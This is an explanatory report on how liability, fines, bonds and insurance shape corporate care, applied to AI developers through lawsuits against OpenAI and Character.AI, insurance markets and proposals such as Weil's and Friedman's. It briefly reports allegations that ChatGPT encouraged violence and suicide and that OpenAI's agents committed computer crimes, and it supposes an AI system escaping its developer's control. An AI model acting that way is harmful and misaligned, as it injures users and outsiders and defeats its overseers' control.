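The estimate changed as the research went on. *Please read more carefully* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008) quotes a draft that found no statistically significant reduction, even after allowing for income, urbanisation, legal strictness and interstate trade. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported an average reduction of 2% from the same early work. The blog post objected to a newspaper headline saying that the laws did not work, on the grounds that a study with weak data can miss a real effect.

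The data have at least two weaknesses. A notification law may prompt more victims to report a theft to the FTC, which would make the law look less effective than it is. Also, a national retailer that improves its security because of California's law protects its customers in states without one, which shrinks the measured difference between states.

A fall in identity theft would not prove that firms had spent more on security, because customers' own precautions might account for all of it. Romanosky's blog post *Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws* (2011) introduces the research by asking readers whether they checked their credit history, closed an account or did nothing when they received a letter about a data breach. The study is therefore weaker evidence about firms' security spending than about the laws' effect on identity theft.

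Kesari's later paper, *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues that treating all breach notification laws alike hides important differences, such as whether a firm must also notify a regulator and whether victims can sue. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws are effective "far from settled".

### Making oil producers post bonds

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that it doesn't contaminate groundwater. A small producer can avoid this expense by going out of business, which leaves the state to pay for plugging the "orphan" well. Texas passed a law in June 2001 to reduce this judgment-proof problem.

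Before the law, producers with a good compliance record could operate by paying a $100 annual fee. Afterwards, every producer needed a bond, which nearly all of them bought from an insurer. If a producer left pollution or unplugged wells behind, the insurer would pay the state up to the value of the bond and then try to recover the money from the producer.

According to Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), a producer could cover up to ten wells with a $25,000 bond, which cost $250 to $625 a year at the usual premium of 1% to 2.5%. If the producer had weak finances or a poor safety record, an insurer might charge 15%, or $3,750, and might also demand collateral. The bond therefore cost a risky firm more than a safe one, unlike a flat fee.

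Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and it could not choose the renewal month. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this schedule to separate the effect of the rule from changes in the oil price and other events. The share of firms leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points when the rule began to apply to them, from a normal rate of about 10%. The table, based on Boomhower's online appendix, shows that small firms accounted for most of the increase. Each year in the table runs from March to February, and the rule took effect during 2002.

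| Firms by output | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The low rates in 2003 suggest that the rule hurried out some firms that would soon have left anyway.

In the 2015 version of the study, the firms that left had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed. Of the firms that left, 22% had wells that would cost more than two years' revenue to plug, compared with 9.5% of those that stayed. About 88% of the leases held by the firms that left passed to other producers. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their output by about 5%, while the largest 20% produced as much as before.

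Harm to the environment fell too. Before the rule, firms going out of business left about 16 orphan wells a month, and afterward they left about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

Only a small part of these improvements came from bad firms leaving. In the 2015 version, whose figures differ slightly, blowouts fell by 67% overall and by 62% among firms that stayed in business. Violations fell by 19% overall and by 16% among those that stayed. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones.

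The evidence on which firms left is stronger than the evidence on pollution. Departures jumped when the rule began and dropped back 12 months later, so they probably did not have another cause. Accidents are too rare for such a precise test, so Boomhower mostly compared the years before the law with the years after it. Some other change in the industry could have made drilling safer at the same time. He checked the state's other new oil and gas rules and found only minor procedural changes. He still found a 51% fall in blowouts when he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

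Some firms may also have left because they couldn't get a bond at a fair price. In 2003, supporters of a bill to relax the law argued that many small producers couldn't get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization. Boomhower replies that many insurers and banks offered bonds, usually for 1% to 3% of the bond's value. The poor records of the firms that left support his view, but an insurer with little information about a small firm could still have overcharged a careful one.

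### Shielding parent companies

Firms in the Texas case had to bear more of the harm, but a 1998 Supreme Court ruling let some American manufacturers bear less. Under the federal Superfund law, the government can make a polluter pay to clean up a toxic site, which costs an average of $43 million for sites on the national priority list. If the polluter is a bankrupt subsidiary, the government may try to make its parent company pay instead.

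Before 1998, whether a parent company was liable for a subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. Some federal appeals courts held the parent liable if it had controlled the subsidiary, or could have. Others did so only if the parent had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent that had not abused the corporate form was liable only if it had itself helped run the polluting plant, beyond the normal supervision of a subsidiary.

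Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. They used reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003, covering the subsidiaries of 6,953 parents. They mainly compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so that a parent's general decline or a change in the use of one chemical would not distort the result.

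Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. The increase was about 17% when the parent's shares were publicly traded. Releases of chemicals known to harm people also rose. Neither output nor employment changed measurably, so the increase was not simply due to higher production. The plants had become 15% to 17% less likely to modify their equipment or processes to reduce pollution.

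To check whether something else that happened in the affected regions after 1998 explained this result, Akey and Appel looked at plants there that had no parent company, and found no increase in their pollution. The result also held when they left out each region in turn. The exact percentage is less certain, because about 85% of the reports listed no ground pollution and an average percentage change is sensitive to how researchers treat so many zeros. Akey and Appel found much the same effect when they treated the zeros another way, but the direction of the change is still more reliable than its size.

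The increase in pollution was concentrated among subsidiaries that were closer to insolvency and parents that were near financial distress or already had environmental debts. It was also larger where executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. Shares in the parents most exposed to the ruling rose by about 1% in the days after the court hearing, where investors may have been able to tell from the judges' questions which way they were leaning. Share prices did not move in response to the ruling itself, which is consistent with investors having already guessed the result.

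### How firms respond to liability

In both Texas and the Bestfoods case, the response was strongest among firms that might not have been able to pay for the damage, as Shavell's theory predicts. A large, solvent driller already expected to pay for its own blowouts, so a bond gave it little new reason to be careful. Liability seems to have worked by changing both how firms operated and which firms operated. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

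The sizes of the effects are harder to compare because nobody has measured how many dollars of expected harm each law moved on to firms. Blowouts fell by more than half in Texas and identity theft by only 6.1%, but without that measurement we cannot conclude that oil producers respond more to liability than companies that hold personal data. Nor can we work out how much more careful a firm would become if it had to bear, say, an extra tenth of the harm.

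Making firms pay for only part of the harm can apparently still do some good. Texas now holds $565 million in bonds, less than 2% of the projected clean-up costs of $37.9 billion, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. The rule's early success with such limited cover fits the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, in which the first dollars of safety spending do the most good.

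A firm can also respond by transferring the hazard to someone else. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that oil and gas wells earning little revenue were especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenues. Wells that changed hands kept producing similar amounts but were less likely to be plugged. The study followed transfers in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania between 1992 and 2023, according to the Ford School of Public Policy. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* reports that plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, so selling one just before it runs dry can save the seller a lot of money.

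Such sales may not be attempts to escape responsibility, since a small firm may run an old well more cheaply than a large one can. Whatever the seller's motive, the new owner is less likely to plug the well. A rule that makes only the current owner responsible can therefore look successful at large firms while the danger moves to small ones.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

The Texas and Bestfoods results apply best to AI harms that happen often and can be traced by the victim. A deployer whose chatbot regularly gives customers costly bad advice is roughly like a driller with leaking wells. If the deployer has little money, making it buy insurance could improve its conduct or drive it out of business. A large developer that can already pay for such mistakes might change as little as the large drillers did.

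Fraud and other misuse of AI have more in common with data breaches, because a criminal does the damage and the victims often can't trace it to the company. Of the three legal changes, mandatory breach notification has the least certain effect on firms. Notification also depends on the firm knowing whose data it has lost, and a developer whose model helps a fraudster usually doesn't know who the victims are.

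A catastrophe could leave even the largest AI developer unable to pay for the damage, so a bond might influence companies as large as those the Texas rule didn't affect. However, no developer has a record of catastrophes from which an insurer could set a premium, whereas an insurer in Texas could look up a driller's violations and estimate the cost of plugging its wells from their depth.

Researchers would also struggle to tell whether such a rule was working. Suppose ten developers each had a 1% chance a year of causing a major disaster. There would be about one disaster every ten years on average, or one every 20 if the rule halved the risk. It could take many decades to detect the difference, and by then the technology would be very different. A regulator would have to judge the rule by the precautions developers took, such as how long they tested a model, and hope that these made a disaster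 less likely.

There is still some reason to think liability could work before the first disaster. Superfund claims often arrive years after the pollution, and many plants never face one, yet manufacturers changed their behaviour within five years of the Bestfoods ruling. In Texas, blowouts fell in 2001, soon after the legislature passed the law and before any producer needed a bond under it. Firms evidently respond to costs they only expect. But manufacturers could learn what to expect from hundreds of earlier clean-ups, whereas an AI developer has to guess what a disaster would involve and how much it would have to pay.

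## What harm to others costs an AI company under current law and insurance

Some of what an AI developer would pay for harming outsiders can now be estimated. California, New York and the European Union have set maximum fines for developers of the most capable models, and state governments and bereaved families are suing AI developers. How much a victim can collect still depends on how much money the developer or its insurer has when payment is due.

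### Fines

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state (usually within 15 days), and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

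New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated much lower limits before she signed the act in December 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society.

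| Law | Maximum fine | What can trigger it | When fines can begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish required documents, report an incident or follow one's own framework; making false statements | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Similar failures | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the rules for these models, withholding information, or refusing the European Commission access to a model | 2 August 2026 |

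Anthropic's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $127,000 a minute. At that rate, the maximum Californian fine for one violation would equal about eight minutes' revenue. The maximum European fine would equal 11 days' revenue, or about $2 billion if the company kept up that pace for a year.

Comparing the Californian fine to eight minutes of revenue makes it look weaker than it is for some duties and stronger than it is for others. A developer deciding whether to obey would compare the fine with what it could save by disobeying, not with its revenue. Reporting an incident may take a few days of staff time, so even a modest chance of a $1 million fine is a good reason to do it. Delaying a model is far more expensive. If a new model would add a tenth to Anthropic's revenue, each week of delay would cost about $130 million in sales. A developer whose framework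 called for such a delay could release the model anyway, pay the maximum fine and still make far more money than if it had waited.

Fines can add up over several violations, and a violation could also help victims in court or worry customers. But neither state's fine grows in proportion to the damage, because a developer that failed to follow its framework would face the same maximum whether the lapse harmed nobody or killed thousands. The fines therefore mainly give developers a reason to follow procedures, and lawsuits have to impose most of the cost of the harm itself.

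### Lawsuits by states and families

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in separate but coordinated cases. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that ChatGPT has encouraged or assisted violence and suicide, given dangerous medical advice and fed users' delusions, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

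These are mostly consumer protection cases, which depend on what a company told the public. The complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research as evidence that it misled the public. If courts accept that argument, breaking a safety promise will become more expensive. The added expense would protect people only if developers responded by keeping their promises rather than making fewer of them.

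Most of the alleged victims are users, but the complaints also allege that OpenAI's autonomous agents committed computer crimes, which can harm people who have never used its products. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tested such agents. To support the claims about agents, the states rely on OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As with the carmakers' risk analyses, a company's candour about a danger can become evidence against it.

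Meta's settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media is the best available guide to the possible cost. Levy puts it at $18 billion, or 18,000 times the maximum Californian fine for one violation. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a news report drawn from the newsletter Platformer, says the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta, though this may be a narrower count. OpenAI faces a coalition of eight states, compared with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Even so, a developer that saw a 5% chance of an $18 billion settlement would have an expected loss of $900 million, enough to justify a great deal of work on child safety.

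Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and British Columbia did in September. The company faces dozens of private suits as well. In the week of the eight states' action, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over children's data, and a legal advocacy group filed four cases for people who say OpenAI's products harmed them. The group had already filed a dozen others, many of which California's courts have combined into one proceeding.

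The lawsuits over children's deaths began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company's users chat with invented characters. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including the claim that the chatbot was a defective product. The parents of a 16-year-old boy brought a similar case against OpenAI that August. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, along with Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and was also a defendant. They didn't disclose the terms, so other developers can't use the settlement to estimate how much a death is likely to cost them.

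Chat records make a chatbot's harm to its users unusually easy to trace. A family suing over a user's death can show what the chatbot wrote and when, although it still has to prove that the conversation contributed to the death. Victims of AI-assisted fraud usually have no such record, so lawsuits may push developers to protect vulnerable users long before developers do much to protect people who don't use their products.

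Some legislators want to limit developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, proposed to protect developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, as long as the developers disclose how their models work and where they fail. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further, proposing to shield developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had published the reports but was careless could therefore owe damages for a single death but not for a disaster that killed 100 people. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

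### What Character.AI's claimants can collect

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with lawsuits still pending. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company acknowledged in its filings that legal costs contributed, but described the business as unsustainable even without them.

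The accounts support that explanation. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from the chief executive's declaration, reports that computing power cost the company $10 million a month in 2025 and that its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August 2026 and entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt.

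The lawsuits seem to have made Character.ai harder to sell. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reports that an early search among 28 potential buyers produced one unusable offer, and the company's banker said that litigation and regulatory problems had deterred bidders. This also hurts claimants, because the company can pay them from the money the sale raises, and that amount falls as buyers become more afraid of the claims.

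Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai chatbot platform at an auction in December with a bid of over $32 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both sales still need court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

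Together the two sales would bring in about $52 million, but the costs of the bankruptcy and any lenders with collateral would normally be paid first. People with injury claims would then share what is left with the other unsecured creditors, in proportion to what each is owed. If $20 million remained to meet $200 million of unsecured claims, a family with a valid claim for $10 million would receive $1 million. The real proportion is not yet known, and the early court filings that Bot Mutiny examined did not cover how the company would treat the lawsuits.

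Claimants probably won't be able to pursue the new owner for what happened before the sale. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is selling its assets free and clear of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. An earlier contract, under which Smirks and Pangs would have paid $10 million, required the court to find that the buyer was not liable for users' past interactions with the chatbots (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). This protection may help claimants, since a buyer that had to take on the lawsuits would have bid less or stayed away. But it also lets a product stay on the market after the company that owed its victims money is gone.

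Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. A company can therefore look able to pay when it chooses its safeguards but be insolvent by the time a court rules against it. Managers who foresee this have less reason to be careful, especially when the company is losing money. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for most individual deaths or injuries, so Garcia's case is more relevant to smaller developers and deployers. People harmed by these smaller companies may have to seek compensation from a wealthier co-defendant, as Google was in Garcia's case, or from an insurer.

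### Which AI risks insurers cover

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for almost any use of AI, in policies that protect directors and professionals. Insurers can survive one very large claim, but a fault in a single model could produce thousands of claims at once, because thousands of businesses may rely on it.

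Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has offered a policy since 2018 that pays when an AI system performs worse than its maker promised. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering companies whose chatbots make costly mistakes. Such policies mainly suit deployers with frequent, moderate losses that an insurer can measure, and they offer little to a bystander injured in a catastrophe.

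AI developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one source said the amount was much lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to pay possible settlements. A developer that insures itself this way still has a reason to prevent losses it can afford to pay, but self-insurance doesn't protect victims if the developer becomes insolvent.

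### When insurers make a company safer

Requiring developers to buy liability insurance would give victims an insurer able to pay them, at least up to the policy limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out when an insurer's influence outweighs moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured.

The paper first considers how far the company already falls short of the best level of care. Insurers can add little where customers and courts already give a company good reason to be careful, as they often do with small risks and faulty products. Catastrophes that harm outsiders leave much more room for improvement. According to the paper, frontier developers are likely to neglect these because they are racing for customers, cannot keep the full benefit of their safety research, and often have overconfident founders.

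An insurer can inspect the company, charge it more for poor safeguards, refuse to cover it, or require it to pay part of each loss. It can also reject a claim if the company broke the policy's terms. Some insurers have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter rules. Others have charged too little to win customers, rewarded superficial compliance, or encouraged companies to hide information.

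The earlier Gordon-Loeb example shows how much an insurer must reward safety for compulsory insurance to help. A firm that could cause a $420 million loss but had only $100 million to lose spent $6.1 million on safety. Suppose the law makes it buy a policy that pays everything above the first $20 million. If the premium doesn't depend on how careful the firm is, the firm counts only its own $20 million and cuts its safety spending to $2.2 million. If the premium falls by a dollar for each dollar the firm takes off the insurer's expected claims, it spends the best amount, $13.5 million. The policy improves safety only if the premium falls by more than 20 cents for each dollar taken off expected claims.

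An insurer of frontier AI would struggle to set accurate premiums because it has no record of AI catastrophes. This is the most serious problem for compulsory insurance, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* looks for solutions in how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. A nuclear insurer can at least inspect a familiar type of reactor, whereas an AI developer may release a new model before an insurer has understood the last one. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, draws a more pessimistic lesson from cybersecurity.

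The paper proposes a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, covering only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A monopoly would not have to undercut rivals to win business, and it could afford experts who work only on these risks. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster, and so would have a reason to support strict inspections. The paper also proposes barring developers from meeting the insurance requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that a developer owns to insure itself, because this leaves the risk with the same owner and brings in no outsider to check the safeguards.

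Cristian Trout, the paper's author, argues that a broader requirement that covered everyday harms but had low limits would be worse, because it would concentrate on losses that companies already have reason to prevent and leave the largest ones uninsured. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research. The jointly owned insurer he prefers is unlikely to appear unless governments require it, and rival developers might not want to show it how their models work.

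### Charging for disasters that nobody can insure

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large to insure. Courts could not collect damages after such a disaster, so they would collect them after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and did limited damage, the developer would pay punitive damages for the risk that the system might have done far worse.

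Suppose a developer's conduct creates a 1% chance each year of a $10 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster from the same cause. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million a year. The smaller accidents happen once a century on average, so a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages for each one to make the developer bear that expected loss. The developer would then have a reason to spend up to $100 million a year to eliminate the risk of disaster, even though it could never pay for the disaster itself.

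The award, like a tax on catastrophic risk, is only as accurate as the estimated probability, here 1 in 100,000. Mock jurors chose far too low a multiple even when researchers gave them the correct table. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a limit that Weil wants to drop. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and the award in this example is 1,000 times the compensation. The proposal also would not charge for a disaster that came without smaller accidents as a warning.

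### Making rivals share the bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) instead proposes raising the amount the industry could pay after a catastrophe. If the developer responsible ran out of money, the other developers would have to cover the rest, much as American insurers contribute when one of them becomes insolvent. He compares the possible damage with the $125 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina and the estimated $16 trillion cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Even the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance would cover less than 0.25% of a loss as large as Katrina's.

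If a disaster cost $600 billion and each of five developers could pay $200 billion, ordinary liability would make the developer responsible pay its $200 billion and leave the victims without the other $400 billion. Under Friedman's rule, the other four developers would cover that shortfall by paying $100 billion each. The developer responsible would lose the same amount either way, so the rule would do little to change how a developer saw its own risk, but it would give each developer a financial stake in its rivals' safety. If each of its four rivals had a 1% yearly chance of causing such a disaster, a developer could expect to pay an average of $4 billion a year for their disasters. Safety research that cut all four rivals' risk by a tenth would save it $400 million a year, so it would have a financial reason to give the research away.

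Critics of shared liability usually object that a developer will be less careful if others pay for part of the damage. Friedman would therefore make the responsible developer pay as much as it can before its rivals contribute. He adds that developers already avoid paying for damage beyond their means, which leaves victims to bear the loss, and that rivals are better placed than victims to object. He would relax the rule for a developer whose collapse might set back important safety work, but would make that developer repay its rivals over time.

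Rivals might not be able to do much about a careless developer. They would need to see its test results and have some power over its decisions, but developers guard their research closely. Agreements between developers might also break competition law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption. His formula for dividing the bill would estimate each developer's risk from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These measure a developer's size better than its care, so a developer that doubled its safety testing might owe as much as before.

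Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would achieve little if courts rarely found the first developer liable. A law like the Illinois bill would have that effect for any disaster caused by mere carelessness, because the first developer would have no liability for its rivals to share.

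## Internal company documents that weighed harm against revenue

Fines and lawsuits affect a safety decision only if someone at the company weighs them against the cost of precautions. Companies rarely publish such comparisons, but a few have become public through court cases and leaks.

### Ford's memo on burning cars

The best-known example concerns the Ford Pinto, a cheap American car of the 1970s. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could puncture it. Ford staff had estimated the costs and benefits of making vehicles leak less fuel in an accident, and Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) printed their figures.

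| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.53 million |
| Cost of modifying vehicles | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

In Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the journalist Mark Dowie inferred that this analysis had delayed safer fuel tanks for the Pinto. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected that account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's staff had studied rollovers in American vehicles generally, not rear-end collisions in the Pinto. According to WardsAuto's summary of Schwartz's article, they wrote the memo for federal safety regulators, who also put a monetary value on life. Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’* adds that the memo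 did not consider what Ford might owe in lawsuits.

The memo was therefore an estimate of the social loss, not a comparison of a repair with Ford's private loss, and it didn't guide the Pinto's design. The estimate was poor because it valued each death at $200,000, a figure Viscusi traces to typical court awards, which fall far short of the value people put on a lower risk of dying. With the other figures unchanged, the modification would have been worthwhile at any value above about $690,000 per death. Viscusi's own figure of $7 million in 2000 prices is well above that, at roughly $1.8 million in early 1970s prices.

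A less famous Ford document is better evidence against the company. At a product review meeting in April 1971, managers discussed a report in which engineers recommended waiting until 1976 to fit protective devices costing $4 to $8 per car. Waiting would save $20.9 million over fitting them in 1974. Ford vice-presidents chaired and attended such meetings. When victims of a Pinto fire sued, Ford objected that the report was irrelevant and prejudicial, and denied acting with malice. In 1981, a California appeal court held that one could reasonably infer from the evidence that managers had delayed the changes to save money.

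The court had to interpret the evidence in the way most favourable to the victims, so its account of Ford's motives should be treated with some caution. But even Schwartz, who had discredited the popular story about the memo, found it plausible that Ford had rejected improvements to the Pinto costing about $9 mainly because of that cost.

### Meta's income from fraudulent advertisements

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had revenue of $164.5 billion in 2024, almost all of it from advertising. Its AI systems estimate how likely an advertiser is to be a fraudster and choose which users see each advertisement, so Meta acts here as a deployer. Users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the systems treat a click as a sign of interest.

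In November 2025, Reuters began publishing a series of articles based on four years of internal documents from Meta's finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety staff. The series appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They estimated that users saw 15 billion clearly suspicious scam ads a day. Safety staff later estimated that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

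Staff also estimated what it would cost Meta to act against these advertisements, and what it might cost not to.

| Item | Meta's internal estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue from scam advertisements with higher legal risk | $3.5 billion every six months |
| Expected regulatory penalties | Up to $1 billion |
| Most revenue that the team vetting advertisers could sacrifice, first half of 2025 | 0.15% of the total, or about $135 million |
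| Verifying the identity of every advertiser | About $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue |
| Liability for users' losses under possible European and British rules | Up to $9.3 billion |

In a document from November 2024, staff compared the $3.5 billion with the likely penalties and concluded that it almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". At that rate, Meta would earn the full $1 billion in about 52 days. The comparison covered Meta's revenue and its own losses but left out the money that users lost to fraudsters. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more thoroughly.

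The 0.15% limit came from a February 2025 document. The manager in charge told staff to be cautious and wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit also had to cover revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake. It was less than 4% of what Meta earned in six months from the legally riskiest scams alone, and it was based on Meta's revenue, not on victims' losses.

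Meta's automated systems banned an advertiser only if they calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud. If Meta could only ban or ignore an advertiser, that threshold would make sense for a company that considered banning an honest advertiser 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudster. But Meta had a third option. It could charge suspected fraudsters more, which made their advertisements less competitive but brought in more money from each one that ran. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly.

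Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took part in at least some of these decisions. In October 2024, executives presented him a "moderate" plan that focused on countries where they expected regulators to act soon. After the meeting, they decided to cut the share of revenue from scams and other prohibited advertisements to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

Zuckerberg's role in a decision about China is less clear. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. Staff then recorded that the team had to pause its work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg had said. Stone replied that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams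 everywhere.

An exchange from May 2025 most clearly links revenue to a particular decision. Staff had found 800 accounts that ran $28 million of prohibited advertisements in a month, mostly under the protection of Meta's large Chinese partners. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish those partners, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million a month. Stone said that these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

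Meta behaved differently in Taiwan, where the government threatened to fine it $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to verify advertisers there. In Meta's own tests, verification cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the places that required it. But its advertising system then showed many of the blocked advertisements to users in other countries, which moved the harm there and recovered much of the revenue.

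Meta's staff planned to announce verification worldwide in 2025, but its leaders cancelled the plan. The documents don't give the reason, so attributing the decision to cost is an inference. If the estimates in the table are all yearly, even making Meta liable for users' losses in Europe and Britain might not have changed the decision. Cutting a $9.3 billion bill by 29% would save $2.7 billion. That is more than the $2 billion cost of verification, but much less than the $9.9 billion total if lost revenue reached the upper estimate of $7.9 billion. The lost revenue from scams is hardly a cost to society, since fraudsters pay for their advertising with money they take from victims.

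Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and had verified more than 90% of them by 2025. So a company in the same business could choose differently, although Google's reasons may have been commercial too.

Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's approach. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure was part of a revenue projection, not a hard limit, and that it was not company policy to act only when compelled. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that 70% of revenue now came from verified advertisers.

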